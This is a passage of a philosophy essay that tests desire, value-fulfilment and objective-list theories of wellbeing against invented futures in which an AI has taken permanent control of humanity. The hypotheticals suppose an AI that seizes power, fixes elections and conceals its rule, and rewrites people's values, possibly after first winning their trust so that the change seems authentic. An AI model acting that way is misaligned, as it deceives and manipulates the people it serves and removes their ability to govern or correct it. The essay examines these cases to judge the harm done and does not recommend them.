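Idealising Ines's desires may not help desire theorists avoid this verdict, because she could know everything about her situation, including what the AI did to her, and still not want self-government back. Information can correct a mistaken belief about cherry pie, but it won't necessarily restore a concern that someone has lost. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that appealing to informed preferences doesn't settle how an AI assistant should help someone whose informed preferences change. A theorist could stipulate that a fully informed Ines would want her freedom back, but this would probably mean assuming that freedom is good for her whatever she wants.

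Another approach is to discount desires produced by manipulation. Wayne Sumner's theory, for example, requires that a person's satisfaction with her life be authentic. Heathwood's *Defective Desires* (2005) argues that a bad origin is not enough to disqualify a desire. Heathwood thinks that if clever marketing makes him want a gadget, and he is still pleased with it after it arrives, he is better off. He can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only if that means one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires, and an AI that shaped someone's desires carefully would leave no such conflicts.

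Even if Heathwood is wrong about the gadget, discounting manipulated desires leaves Ines's score at 36. The AI removed a desire rather than adding one, so there is no new desire to discount, and her love for her family and her boats is as authentic as it ever was.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes asking whether people can refuse, revise their aims and help govern the systems that structure their choices, as well as whether they get what they appear to want. Reshaped custody fails that test. But if these abilities matter to Ines's wellbeing even when she doesn't want them, the test relies on more than a desire theory.

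To change the verdict while keeping wellbeing tied to desire, a theorist has to count the desire that Ines lost. Counting it at full weight brings her score back down to 30, the same as in open custody. The usual objection is that people outgrow many desires, and it would be odd to hold them to every one. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then strongly wanting not to when the day comes. It seems better for him not to jump.

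Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Heathwood presumably wanted to skydive only if he still felt like it at forty. People who want a particular kind of funeral want it even though they will have no desires by then. If someone had asked Ines, before the change, whether she wanted self-government even if the AI made her stop caring about it, she might well have said yes. The skydiving case would then be no reason to ignore her wish. Heathwood still excludes it under his own theory, because in *Defective Desires* he requires that a person still have a desire when it is fulfilled.

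*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* recommends what it calls preference-affecting views, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but there is no value in creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. On such a view, the AI can't make up for removing Ines's wish by giving her a passion for a new game. These views explain well why the pill seems bad for Arneson, but they would also rule out some apparent benefits. Heathwood's *Opinionated Guide* mentions a person who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if he did. It seems strange to say that he would gain nothing from acquiring and satisfying a craving for it.

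Heathwood prefers to accept the result. He imagines a "Brand-New Life" in which a billionaire moves someone to a new city with a new career and new friends, and a complacency pill gradually makes her want all of it and stop missing her old life. He thinks she would be better off because far more of her desires would be fulfilled. Yet he says he wouldn't take the offer, and that refusing it doesn't seem irrational. Welfare is only one way we rank lives, and in *Defective Desires* he suggests that we often confuse it with others, such as dignity and achievement. A desire theorist can therefore think that reshaped Ines is doing well but living a less dignified life.

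Surveys give this position some support. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well life went for Richard, a fictional painter. The researchers varied his happiness, his success and whether he had ever wanted to be a painter. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect. Reshaped Ines is happy and has what she wants, so many people would probably rate her life highly. However, her case is difficult because somebody else altered her wants, which was not true of any version of Richard.

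### People who remember freedom and people born into custody

Suppose Ines has a granddaughter, Pilar, who grows up under open custody. Pilar knows that humans once governed themselves and thinks of it much as we think of life in a medieval village. She has never wanted a say in the laws. Her desires match those of reshaped Ines, and she also scores 36 if her other wants have the same weights. Counting lost desires lowers Ines's score to 30 but leaves Pilar's at 36, because nobody removed a desire from Pilar.

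Pilar may still be missing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what the alternatives are like, though he might be better off outside. A defender of an informed-desire theory can say that Pilar, like the monk, would want something different if she knew what it was like. But as with Griffin's caviar, self-government would benefit her only once she came to want it.

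Pilar's loss is easier to see when we compare whole lives. In the free future, she would have grown up wanting a say and having one, and would score 42. Parfit allows such comparisons even when a person would be content either way. For example, if someone would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home reading *King Lear*, staying at home gives her the better evening. By this reasoning, Pilar loses 6 points under custody, half of what her grandmother loses under open custody.

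However, those 6 points come from a desire that exists only in the free future, where upbringing creates it and society fulfils it. On a preference-affecting view, creating and fulfilling a desire earns no credit, so Pilar loses nothing. This view therefore provides the strongest objection to rewriting Ines's desires but the weakest objection to custody for people born into it. A summing theory implies that Pilar does lose something, but also that Ines benefits when her wish is removed.

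Pilar's contentment might not last. If she reads enough history, she may come to want what her grandmother wanted. Her score would then drop from 36 to 30, so reading history would have made her worse off.

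## Whether wanting humans to shape the future affects one's own welfare

The desires discussed so far are about Ines's own life, such as her desire for a say in the laws she lives under. Many people also want humanity to govern itself long after they are dead. Custody frustrates that desire too, but it is not obvious that this makes their own lives go worse.

The usual reason to doubt that wanting humans to shape the future affects one's own welfare is Parfit's example of a stranger. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover, and the stranger did, but Parfit never heard about it. A theory that counts every desire implies that the recovery made Parfit's own life better, which is hard to believe. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) lists odder desires that raise the same problem: that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, that Napoleon's favourite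 colour was blue, and that people in the 29th century flourish. Wanting those future people to flourish is very close to wanting them to govern themselves.

Counting only informed desires doesn't solve the problem. Lukas quotes James Griffin's remark that Leonardo da Vinci had an informed desire for humans to fly. If all informed desires count, the Wright brothers improved Leonardo's life almost four centuries after he died. The problem also doesn't depend on Parfit's ignorance. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, observes that even if Parfit kept hoping for years and then learned that the stranger had recovered, the recovery still wouldn't seem to benefit him.

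Philosophers have proposed several limits on which desires count. They give different verdicts on the wish for human self-government.

### Three people who died before the takeover

Suppose three people from Ines's town died ten years before the AI took control. Bruno cared about his garden and his grandchildren and never thought about who would govern in later centuries. Hanne often read about AI and badly wanted humans to stay in charge, but did nothing about it. Teresa campaigned for forty years for laws to keep AI under human control. She gave up a career as a cellist to do it and saw little of her son.

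All three died confident that humans would keep control. Their experiences were the same as if the free future had followed, so a hedonist will say that the takeover did them no harm. On the invented scale used for Ines's desires, the wish for lasting human self-government has a strength of 0 for Bruno, 4 for Hanne and 9 for Teresa. Frustration again counts as a negative number, so Hanne can lose at most 8 points, and Teresa can lose at most 18 through this desire.

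### Harm after death

Teresa can lose those 18 points only if events after her death can make her life worse. Heathwood (2026) writes in *Posthumous Harm* that the most important argument for this possibility starts from harms that people never feel. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a woman called Judy who spends thirty years building up an institution. It collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends hide the news from her. If the collapse makes Judy's life worse, it is hard to see why the same collapse a month after her death would not, since she feels nothing of it in either case.

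One possible reason is that after her death there is no Judy left to harm. Most defenders of posthumous harm reply that the person is harmed at the time when she had the desire. Heathwood thinks this does not require later events to change the past. He imagines Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another five years later, she makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, without causing anything to happen in the past. In the same way, the takeover makes it true that Teresa spent forty years wanting something she would never get.

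A harder problem is that past desires, such as Heathwood's old wish to go skydiving at forty, seem not to matter once they are gone. Teresa is dead when the AI takes over, so her desire is gone too. Her defender can reply that she never changed her mind, but Heathwood finds this inadequate. He discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If the boy lost this wish through a blow to the head rather than a change of mind, it would still seem irrelevant when he turned fifty, even if at six he had wanted the ride regardless of what he would want later. Anyone who counts the takeover as a loss for Teresa therefore has to explain why a desire ended by death still matters when one ended by a head injury does not.

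### Limits that exclude the distant future

The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed that a desire affects someone's welfare only if what she wants could not happen unless she existed at the time. Ines's wish for a say in the laws passes this test, because she cannot have a say when she does not exist. Her losses in the earlier table therefore still count. The wish for humanity to govern itself in the 24th century fails the test, because humanity could do so without Hanne or Teresa. Even Teresa's wish for her campaign to succeed fails if the success would come after her death.

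Overvold wanted to make room for self-sacrifice. If every desire counts toward welfare, then whenever someone does what she most wants, she seems to be doing what is best for her, even if she gives up her career for strangers. Heathwood argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that even a completely unrestricted theory can allow for self-sacrifice if it takes the right form. Overvold's test also counts too many desires. Barrett mentions the desire to do one's duty. Nobody can do her duty without existing, so this desire passes the test, and a person who most wants to do her duty may count as better off for doing it, even if it harms her terribly.

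In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester (2023) starts from Parfit's example of the stranger and argues that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it is fulfilled. On this view, the takeover did not harm Hanne or Teresa, since neither learned of it. The free future would not have benefited them either, because they wouldn't have lived to see humans keep control.

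If Hanne had lived to see open custody, her frustrated desire could count against her even with the awareness requirement, because she would know that humans will never govern themselves again. Under concealed custody, she would instead believe that her wish was coming true.

Heathwood requires that a person still have a desire when it is fulfilled. This seems to exclude desires about the distant future too, but Lukas notes that whether it does depends on how one describes the case. Suppose Hanne wants humans to govern themselves in the 24th century. If they do not, that happens long after her desire has ended. But it may already be true while she is alive that they will not. If that is enough for the desire and its frustration to overlap, then the requirement no longer excludes the case of Parfit's stranger, because it may already be true, while Parfit still cares, that the stranger will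 recover one day.

### Limits that count the campaigner but not the bystander

Many people would say that the takeover was a misfortune for Teresa in a way it was not for Hanne. Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life seems to explain this. Hanne's wish is about humanity, while Teresa's is partly about whether her life's work succeeds.

Lukas objects that a desire can too easily be rephrased to meet Parfit's restriction. Instead of wanting the stranger to recover, Parfit might want to live his life in a world where the stranger recovers. That desire is about Parfit's own life, but it seems no more relevant to his welfare. Hanne could similarly want to belong to a species that always governs itself. The restriction needs an account of which desires are really about a person's life, and Lukas knows of no plausible one.

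Griffin suggested looking at the role a desire plays in someone's life. He wants a stranger he meets to succeed and his own children to prosper, but only his children's prosperity is a central aim of his. Human self-government was a central aim for Teresa but only a hope for Hanne.

Lukas tests this idea by changing the story of the stranger so that Parfit makes the stranger's recovery one of his main goals. Parfit offers some encouraging words, then chokes to death on a chicken bone while enrolling in medical school. Years later the stranger remembers the words, takes his medicine and recovers. Parfit has achieved his goal, but he knows nothing about it and his experiences are the same as before. Lukas thinks that anyone who saw no benefit to Parfit in the original story has no good reason to see one here. By the same reasoning, either both Hanne and Teresa lose something when the AI takes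 over, or neither does.

The best reply is that Teresa gave something up. *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (Portmore 2007) argues that a goal matters more to someone's welfare the more she has invested in it, as measured by what she has sacrificed. Portmore rejects the philosopher Simon Keller's view that the amount of effort that helps to bring about the goal matters. For example, reading all of Hemingway might take more trips to the library than reading all of Tolstoy, only because Hemingway's books are shorter. Keller's view implies that a reader who found the two authors equally rewarding would do better to choose Hemingway just because it took more effort, which Portmore finds implausible.

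Portmore proposes instead that it is good for people when their sacrifices turn out not to have been in vain. His example is Dr Smith, who neglects her family for years to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She discovers one, but dies before she can publish it, and a stranger destroys her records. Since she wanted to cure people and not merely to make a discovery, her sacrifices were in vain, and Portmore regards this as a terrible misfortune for her. Teresa's case is similar because she wanted the laws to keep humans in charge, not merely to be passed.

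Suppose Teresa's life would have been worth 60 points if she had stayed a cellist, and that campaigning reduced this to 40. On Portmore's view, success can restore at most the 20 points she sacrificed, since redeeming a sacrifice can only make up for it. If custody makes her work pointless, she stays at 40. Hanne sacrificed nothing, so she has nothing to redeem. The same is true of a campaigner who worked as hard as Teresa but loved every rally and would rather have been there than anywhere else. That campaigner might still lose out in other ways, because Portmore doesn't claim that only redeemed sacrifices matter.

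Redemption also depends on what Teresa's work contributed. If humans keep control for reasons unrelated to her campaign, the free future may not redeem her sacrifices at all. But custody might redeem them in part. Portmore describes a father who takes a second job to pay for his daughter's education. She dies before starting college, and he and his wife use the money for a more comfortable retirement. If he would have been willing to work for that too, his sacrifice was not in vain. Suppose Teresa's laws failed to keep humans in charge but are the reason the AI is kind. If she would have thought that result worth half of what she gave up, her life is worth about 50.

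### For whose sake people want it

Barrett limits the theory in a way that can count against Teresa. He thinks getting something is good for a person only to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. On his view, a father who wants his daughter to win an award benefits from her winning only if he wants it for his own sake, not just for hers. The stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, because he wants it for the stranger's sake. Barrett thinks people in close relationships often want each other's lives to go well also for their own sake, which explains why a child's misfortune can harm a parent.

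In an example close to Teresa's case, Barrett describes a friend who campaigns for a local law for the sake of disadvantaged people in the community, and concludes that passing the law would not in itself be good for the friend. If Teresa campaigned purely for the sake of people not yet born, custody frustrates nothing she wanted for her own sake. Custody could do much more harm to a campaigner who wanted to be the woman who saved human freedom.

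People's motives are often mixed. Barrett allows that someone working on a joint project can want it to succeed partly for her own sake and partly for her partner's. If 2 of the 9 points of Teresa's desire are for her own sake, the free future is 4 points better for her than custody. This assumes that desires about events after death can affect a person's welfare. Barrett's theory leaves that open, though he is inclined to think they cannot.

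Barrett and Portmore can therefore disagree most about the most selfless campaigners. On Portmore's view, the more Teresa gives up for other people, the more she stands to lose if the cause fails. On Barrett's view, she loses nothing from its failure if she wants nothing from it for herself. They disagree partly about what a theory should explain. Barrett's limit on which desires count explains why helping strangers can be a real sacrifice, while Portmore's view explains why it seems worse to have made that sacrifice for nothing. A theorist could accept both explanations by limiting desires as Barrett does and treating redeemed sacrifice as a separate good, but the theory would then no longer explain wellbeing by desire alone.

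### The case for no limit

Lukas accepts that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit, a conclusion the other theorists are trying to avoid. He thinks the benefit is so small that people mistake it for none at all. A person has a huge number of desires over a lifetime, and most of the strongest are about her own life and surroundings, such as the desires to keep breathing, stop an itch, or see her family do well. Satisfying one mild wish about a stranger therefore adds almost nothing to her total welfare. Lukas thinks it should still add something, because Parfit cares whether the man recovers.

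This works less well for Hanne, whose wish for human self-government was strong and lasted for years. If her other desires add up to 38, she scores 42 in the free future and 34 if custody follows, a loss of almost a fifth. Lukas could reply that 38 leaves out the many small desires of daily life. If they bring the figure to 4,000, the same 8-point loss is only about 0.2 per cent of her total. But counting them would also make every other large concern a tiny part of the total, including Ines's own wish for a say in the laws, and few people would take that as evidence that losing her say hardly matters.

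Lukas can explain much of the apparent difference between Hanne and Teresa without a special rule for central aims. Teresa wanted human self-government more strongly, and pursuing it gave her many other desires, such as the desire for a particular law to last. Custody frustrates some of those too, so on his view she loses at least 18 points.

The table shows how much worse custody is than the free future for each person. It assumes that harm after death is possible wherever a limit allows it, and that Hanne wants self-government only for other people's sake.

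| View | Bruno | Hanne | Teresa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (Lukas) | 0 | 8 | 18 or more |
| Person must exist at the time (Overvold) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person must be aware of the outcome (Forrester) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desires about one's own life (Parfit) | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Central aims (Griffin) | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Desires for one's own sake (Barrett) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Redeemed sacrifice (Portmore) | 0 | 0 | up to 20 |

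Bruno loses nothing on any of these views. His main wish about the future was for his grandchildren to do well, and custody may fulfil it.

### Whether people's projects need human control or only human survival

Even people like Bruno may depend on the future more than they realise. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued for this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In another version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile and no new generation will follow.

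Scheffler expects many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher might see no point in starting work on a cancer treatment that would take decades, and novelists and scholars might also lose heart. He calls the survival of other people after one's own death the "collective afterlife". He concludes that in some ways it matters more to us than our own survival, because we find our activities worthwhile even though we know we will die.

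This is a conjecture about how people would react, and it may not apply equally to everything they value. In a reply in the same book, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that some things, such as friendship and enjoying music, would keep their value without future generations, and if he is right, Bruno might go on gardening.

Scheffler's argument concerns the end of humanity, but his example can be adapted to custody. Suppose people learn that thirty days after their death an AI will take permanent control and treat everyone as it treats Ines. The cancer researcher's future patients will still exist. The AI may find a cure before she does, but an equally capable AI would do the same in the free future, so if her work seems pointless, the reason is that an AI can do it, not that humans have lost control. The novelist can still hope for readers, and the choir will still have singers. But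 Teresa and someone drafting a constitution meant to last for centuries would have good reason to despair. Most of the activities in Scheffler's argument seem to need human survival but not human control, except for projects that aim to influence how later generations govern themselves.

Expecting custody could make people with such projects worse off while they are alive. Even a hedonist can count a campaigner's despair at learning that she will fail. But this harm occurs only if she expects to fail, so it did not affect Teresa, who died confident of success, and it does not affect people whose custody is concealed from them.

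Scheffler thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Traditions may need more than human survival for this, because they can last only if later people care enough to keep them going. In open custody, Ines's daughters can join her choir and teach its songs to their own children. In managed custody, they can do so only if the AI arranges their lives to allow it. Teresa's cause also depends on successors. In open custody, people could still read her speeches and agree with them, but could not act on them. In reshaped custody, people could still read them, but nobody would want what she was asking for.

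## Value-fulfilment and agential theories: living by one's values without power

Desire theories have trouble with wants that people don't care about on reflection, such as the addict's craving for Parfit's drug. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) describes a diner waiting for ketchup, who may for a moment want it more intensely than anything else. If intensity decides how much a desire matters, getting the ketchup benefits her enormously. Raibley thinks it barely benefits her, because people don't take a craving for ketchup to represent who they are.

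Value-fulfilment theories therefore base wellbeing on a person's values. On Raibley's account, to value something is to have a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire, enjoyment or love, and to identify with that attitude over a long period. People who identify with an attitude don't experience it as alien, feel no conflict about it, and treat it as a reason for what they do. They needn't think what they value is objectively good. Someone can value owning a house near the sea without any view about whether such houses are worthwhile. The stronger the attitude and the more stably the person identifies with it, the more the value matters to their wellbeing.

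Raibley calls his theory "well-being as agential flourishing". An agent, in his sense, is someone who orders her life by her own values. She flourishes if she has values, realises them through her own activity, and would probably still have succeeded if her circumstances had been somewhat different. To meet that last condition, she needs health, reasonably good spirits, and what Raibley calls "redundant strategies, capabilities, and resources". He counts health and happiness as parts of wellbeing, and not only as means to it, because they make a person's success secure.

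Valerie Tiberius pays more attention to how values fit together over a lifetime. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she holds that a life goes well to the extent that a person pursues and fulfils values that suit her emotions, can be realised together, and seem to her to make her life go well. Her example is Bob, who values both his work and his family, although they compete for his time. Giving up his family probably wouldn't make him better at his work, because overwork and loneliness would damage his health and eventually his work too. Tiberius thinks Bob has no single best life but a set of roughly equally good ones, which his choices change as he gets older.

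### Two people in the same town

Marek and Renata are Ines's neighbours. Marek makes violins, has three children and goes to church every Sunday. Renata sat on the town council for twenty years before the AI took control, and she values self-government above everything else. She also has a family and looks in on her elderly neighbours.

*Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) describes a way to score such lives that resembles Parfit's sum of desires but weights values by their importance to the person. The weights below are again invented. In managed custody, the AI has decided that Marek would be healthier working in an orchard and has moved Renata's family to a town where she has no time for neighbours.

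| Value | Free future | Open custody | Managed custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek: family | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Marek: making violins | +7 | +7 | −7 |
| Marek: faith | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Marek: self-government | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Marek's total** | **24** | **22** | **8** |
| Renata: family | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Renata: helping neighbours | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Renata: self-government | +9 | −9 | −9 |
| **Renata's total** | **20** | **2** | **−8** |

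Open custody lowers Marek's score by 2 points and Renata's by 18. Marek would lose more if his private values had a public side, for example if his church wanted land for a chapel and the AI refused. Moving from open to managed custody lowers Marek's score by a further 14 points and Renata's by only 10, because making violins matters more to him than helping neighbours does to her.

If the AI had left Marek at his workbench, the table would show no difference between open and managed custody for him. The two would still differ under Raibley's full theory, because Raibley counts choosing values and deliberating about how to act on them as part of exercising agency. In managed custody, Marek's thoughts about where to live and what to do have no effect. If he came to care more about teaching than about making violins, he couldn't change his work to match.

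The table also leaves out Renata's health, good judgement and happiness, so it makes her life in open custody look worse than Raibley would judge it. He describes a wealthy political dissident who values democratic reform above all else and protests although she knows she will go to prison. If the protest succeeds, she realises her most important value but loses her comfort and perhaps her health. Renata, by contrast, can protest safely every day and still live comfortably, but she will never change anything.

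Her score might rise for a more troubling reason. Raibley discusses an American who wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop but does nothing about it, perhaps because he thinks he can do nothing. Raibley concludes that protecting the rainforest isn't one of the man's values in the relevant sense, since it doesn't guide what he does. On this view, Hanne, who badly wanted humans to stay in charge but never acted on it, lost nothing when the AI took over. Renata did act on it for twenty years, but if she now accepts that she can do nothing for self-government and stops trying, it may no longer count as one of her values, and her score in open custody would rise from 2 to 11. Her powerlessness would then harm her only until she gave in to it. She could keep the value by continuing to organise her life around it, for example by teaching children how the council used to work,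 but then the loss of self-government would still lower her wellbeing.

### Success that the AI delivers

Renata spent years trying to shorten the waiting list at the town's clinic, and under the AI there is no waiting list. Raibley wouldn't count this as her success, because he thinks a person realises a value only if she helps bring about the result. She needn't do it alone. Someone who raises money for charities that help save the rainforest has contributed enough.

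This leaves Renata some room for public service in open custody. If the AI asks her where to put a footbridge and takes her advice, the footbridge is partly her doing, even if the AI would have found a good site without her. But she doesn't have self-government, because the AI was free to ignore her advice, and she wouldn't have it even if the AI enacted every law she would have voted for.

Tiberius thinks that each value comes with its own standards of success, and some require more personal effort than others. Marek can't fulfil his love of violin-making by collecting violins that the AI has made. But if he thinks that being a good father includes having healthy children, a cure that the AI discovers can help him succeed as a father. He still couldn't leave fatherhood entirely to the AI, because Tiberius thinks wellbeing also requires people to pursue their values.

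Raibley and Tiberius have since moved closer together on this point. In their joint chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, they treat having values and realising them through one's own agency as the most essential part of wellbeing, according to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (2026).

Even this requirement doesn't rule out a marriage that the AI arranged. On Raibley's account, people realise the value of a relationship by maintaining it. If Marek and his wife look after each other for thirty years, the marriage is their success, even though the AI matched them.

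### Happiness that is informed and one's own

The philosopher Wayne Sumner also bases wellbeing on a person's own point of view, but he looks at whether she is happy with her life. Her happiness must be authentic, meaning that she is informed about her life and her values are her own. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains that for Sumner a person is well enough informed if learning more wouldn't change how she evaluates her life. The standard example of uninformed happiness is a businessman who dies happy without discovering that his wife was unfaithful, his children were pretending to love him, and his partner was stealing from the firm.

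This condition can give Marek and Renata different results in concealed custody, although the AI deceives them both. If Marek learned that the elections were fixed, he might say that his life had been good anyway. Renata, who is back on the council and proud of her work, would probably say that her career had been a farce. Sumner would let each of them judge, so the deception may not harm Marek's wellbeing but may undermine most of Renata's. Raibley and Tiberius would also say that Renata is failing, whether or not she finds out, because fulfilling a value depends on the facts.

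Petersen objects that the information condition excludes misery as well as happiness. He imagines someone pointing a toy gun at your head, counting to ten and walking away. You would not have been frightened if you had known the gun was a toy, so the condition seems to imply that you were not badly off during those ten seconds, which is hard to believe. It would similarly imply that terror does not make a man badly off when he lies awake under custody, wrongly convinced that the AI is about to starve the town. The condition is more plausible as a limit on which happiness counts than on which suffering counts.

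Daniel Haybron thinks that even well-informed people can be wrong about what suits them. According to a review of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that an important part of wellbeing is self-fulfilment, which includes being happy in a way that fits one's own emotional nature. By happiness he means a lasting emotional condition of being at ease, absorbed in what one does, and glad about one's life. One of his examples is Claudia, a lawyer who values wealth and status more than happiness. She gets the wealth and status, but the work leaves her anxious and unfulfilled. Haybron thinks she would be better off in another job, even though she wouldn't choose it.

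Renata's loss then depends on her temperament as well as her values. If council work made her feel alive and nothing else does, custody is very bad for her. But she may be more like Haybron's character Angela, a diplomat who gives up a retirement she has looked forward to and takes one more assignment because she is the best person for it. Haybron thinks this choice makes Angela's life more admirable but lowers her wellbeing. If Renata served on the council mainly because someone had to, custody may be better for her than serving, as retirement would have been for Angela.

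### When the AI changes what people value

Desire theorists had difficulty saying what Ines loses when reshaped custody removes her wish for self-government. Theories based on values may have the same difficulty. In a footnote, Raibley considers a drug that makes people value taking it, so that they stably identify with their desire for the next dose. He accepts that the doses could then benefit them, and argues that every theory based on a person's own attitudes must accept something similar.

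Raibley's later account partly supports an objection, because it adds that a flourishing agent's values develop in response to evidence about the world and herself. Ines stopped valuing self-government because the AI edited her, not because of anything she learned, and this counts against her being a flourishing agent. However, the account also favours agents whose values can all be realised together and who have little inner conflict, and the change improved Ines's life in both ways. Raibley doesn't say how to weigh these considerations.

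Tiberius allows criticism of a person's values only from within that person's own outlook. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of her book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* discusses a contented slave and a man who happily spends his life counting blades of grass. Tiberius concedes that under certain conditions such lives could go well for the people living them. She can still object to a value if their other values conflict with it. Ines, for instance, may still value thinking for herself, and would be appalled to learn what the AI had done. To prevent this, the AI would have to remove that value too, and then perhaps her admiration for her grandmother, who marched for the vote. The more her values support one another, the more of them the AI would have to change. If it changed them all, Tiberius would have no grounds for criticism.

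Sumner's requirement that a person's values be her own gives the clearest objection to reshaped custody. Hawkins explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that Sumner draws on the philosopher John Christman's test of whether someone would have resisted acquiring a value if she had paid attention to how it was happening. The test can also apply to losing a value. Ines would have resisted, so her later contentment isn't authentic.

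But Hawkins shows that people can pass this test for bad reasons. She imagines a girl whose loving parents send her to a school that teaches women to be subservient. The girl trusts the people around her, so she might not have resisted the lessons even if she had thought carefully about them. Pilar, who grew up under custody, could pass in the same way if kind teachers taught her that politics was best left to the AI. Ines would have passed too if she had trusted the AI as she trusts her doctor. An AI could therefore reshape people without making their happiness inauthentic by this test if it won their trust first.

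Haybron's verdict would depend on how much of Renata the AI changed. If it removed her interest in politics but left her temperament alone, she might feel flat without knowing why, and Haybron could say that she was unfulfilled. If it altered her temperament as well, her new life would suit her. He could then object only that her happiness wasn't autonomous, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that a lack of autonomy makes happiness any less one's own.

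### Whether Renata should find new values

Suppose the AI leaves Renata's mind alone, but Marek advises her to forget the council and find something else to care about. Tiberius discusses similar advice for Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment but has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. A friend might help Jane find an art she is better at. Renata's obstacle is a ruler rather than a lack of talent, and advising people to adapt to their rulers usually sounds like capitulation. People under an ordinary dictator also have a reason to stay discontented, since their discontent may help bring him down, but Renata's discontent can't bring down her ruler. Tiberius defines the best life for a person as the one with the most value fulfilment available to her in her environment, and custody is a permanent part of Renata's environment.

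Tiberius thinks a helper may set aside someone's current values if those values are truly harmful, the person is able to change, the two have the right sort of relationship, and the helper knows enough to judge. Renata's devotion to self-government harms her less clearly than an addiction would. She may also find it hard to change after twenty years on the council. Tiberius points out that a lawyer with that much experience can expect less from starting medical school than a student can. But Marek has known Renata for years, and she trusts him. The AI may know her even better, but she has reason to suspect its motives, because it would lose a critic if she changed her values.

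The best advice for Renata may be to keep valuing self-government but pursue it on a smaller scale. In open custody, Ines's choir can still elect a committee and argue about its rules, and Renata could run it. This would be real self-government, though over very little. Advising her to stop minding who makes the laws is closer to telling her to give up, but on Tiberius's theory, following that advice could still be good for her.

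If Renata stopped caring about self-government and took up painting, with an importance of 5, she would score 16 in open custody, far above 2 but still below the 20 she would have had in the free future. If painting came to matter to her as much as the council once did, she would score 20 in both. The only loss from custody in the table would then be the bad years before she learned to paint.

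## Objective-list theories: knowledge, friendship, autonomy and other goods

Theories based on what Ines wants or values cannot easily explain what she loses when the AI removes her wish to govern herself. Objective-list theorists can say that if governing herself was good for her before the change, it would still be good for her now, even though she no longer misses it.

### What belongs on the list

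Published lists overlap but differ on whether to include autonomy, the good that matters most here. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, suggests loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Tollefsen (2020), in *The Good of Play in John Finnis’s Natural Law and Natural Rights*, gives the legal philosopher's seven basic goods as life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

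Only Rice lists autonomy by name. Finnis's practical reasonableness, the good of using one's own intelligence to decide how to live, comes close to it. Fletcher leaves out both autonomy and knowledge. He suspects that when knowledge seems to benefit someone, the benefit comes from achieving an intellectual aim or exercising an intellectual virtue. He gives no argument against autonomy, which he leaves untested for lack of space. On his list as it stands, open custody might harm Ines by damaging her self-respect, if she came to think of herself as a pet. But she might not think this, since everyone she knows is in the same position, and under concealed custody she would never have the thought.

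Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, tests whether a good belongs on the list by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of that good. If that life seems better for the person, and nothing else explains why, the good belongs on the list. He thinks autonomy passes. People who run their own lives miss some pleasures and ruin some friendships, so a more autonomous life need not contain more of the other goods. We can therefore imagine two lives equal in everything else, and he finds the more autonomous one better. He adds that we feel sorry for people who lack autonomy and have nothing to make up for it, but we don't feel sorry for people just because they fail to live morally good lives.

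Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, relies partly on the observation that people who have always been free seldom take any pleasure in their freedom, but find it very depressing when their democracy fails. This is weaker evidence about custody than it seems, because people who lose a democracy usually have reason to fear censorship and prison as well, and Ines doesn't. Reichlin also cites evidence that losing autonomy is one of the main reasons wellbeing declines in old age. But old people typically lose control over their daily lives, which is closer to managed custody than to open custody.

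### Knowledge, friendship, play and beauty

Ines could know far more under open custody than anyone does today. The AI can explain physics to her better than any human teacher could, and Hooker ranks explanatory knowledge well above isolated facts such as old batting averages. He thinks knowledge benefits even people who stumble on it, so it doesn't matter that the AI told her the answers. But an equally capable AI could teach her just as much in the free future.

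In concealed custody, Ines is wrong about who governs her. Hooker thinks knowing important facts about one's own life matters more than knowing general truths about physics, and that knowing something true of both oneself and everyone else is better still. The AI's rule over Ines and everyone else is a fact of this kind, so learning physics does little to make up for not knowing it. In reshaped custody, she also lacks important self-knowledge if the AI hides what it did and she believes age made her indifferent to politics.

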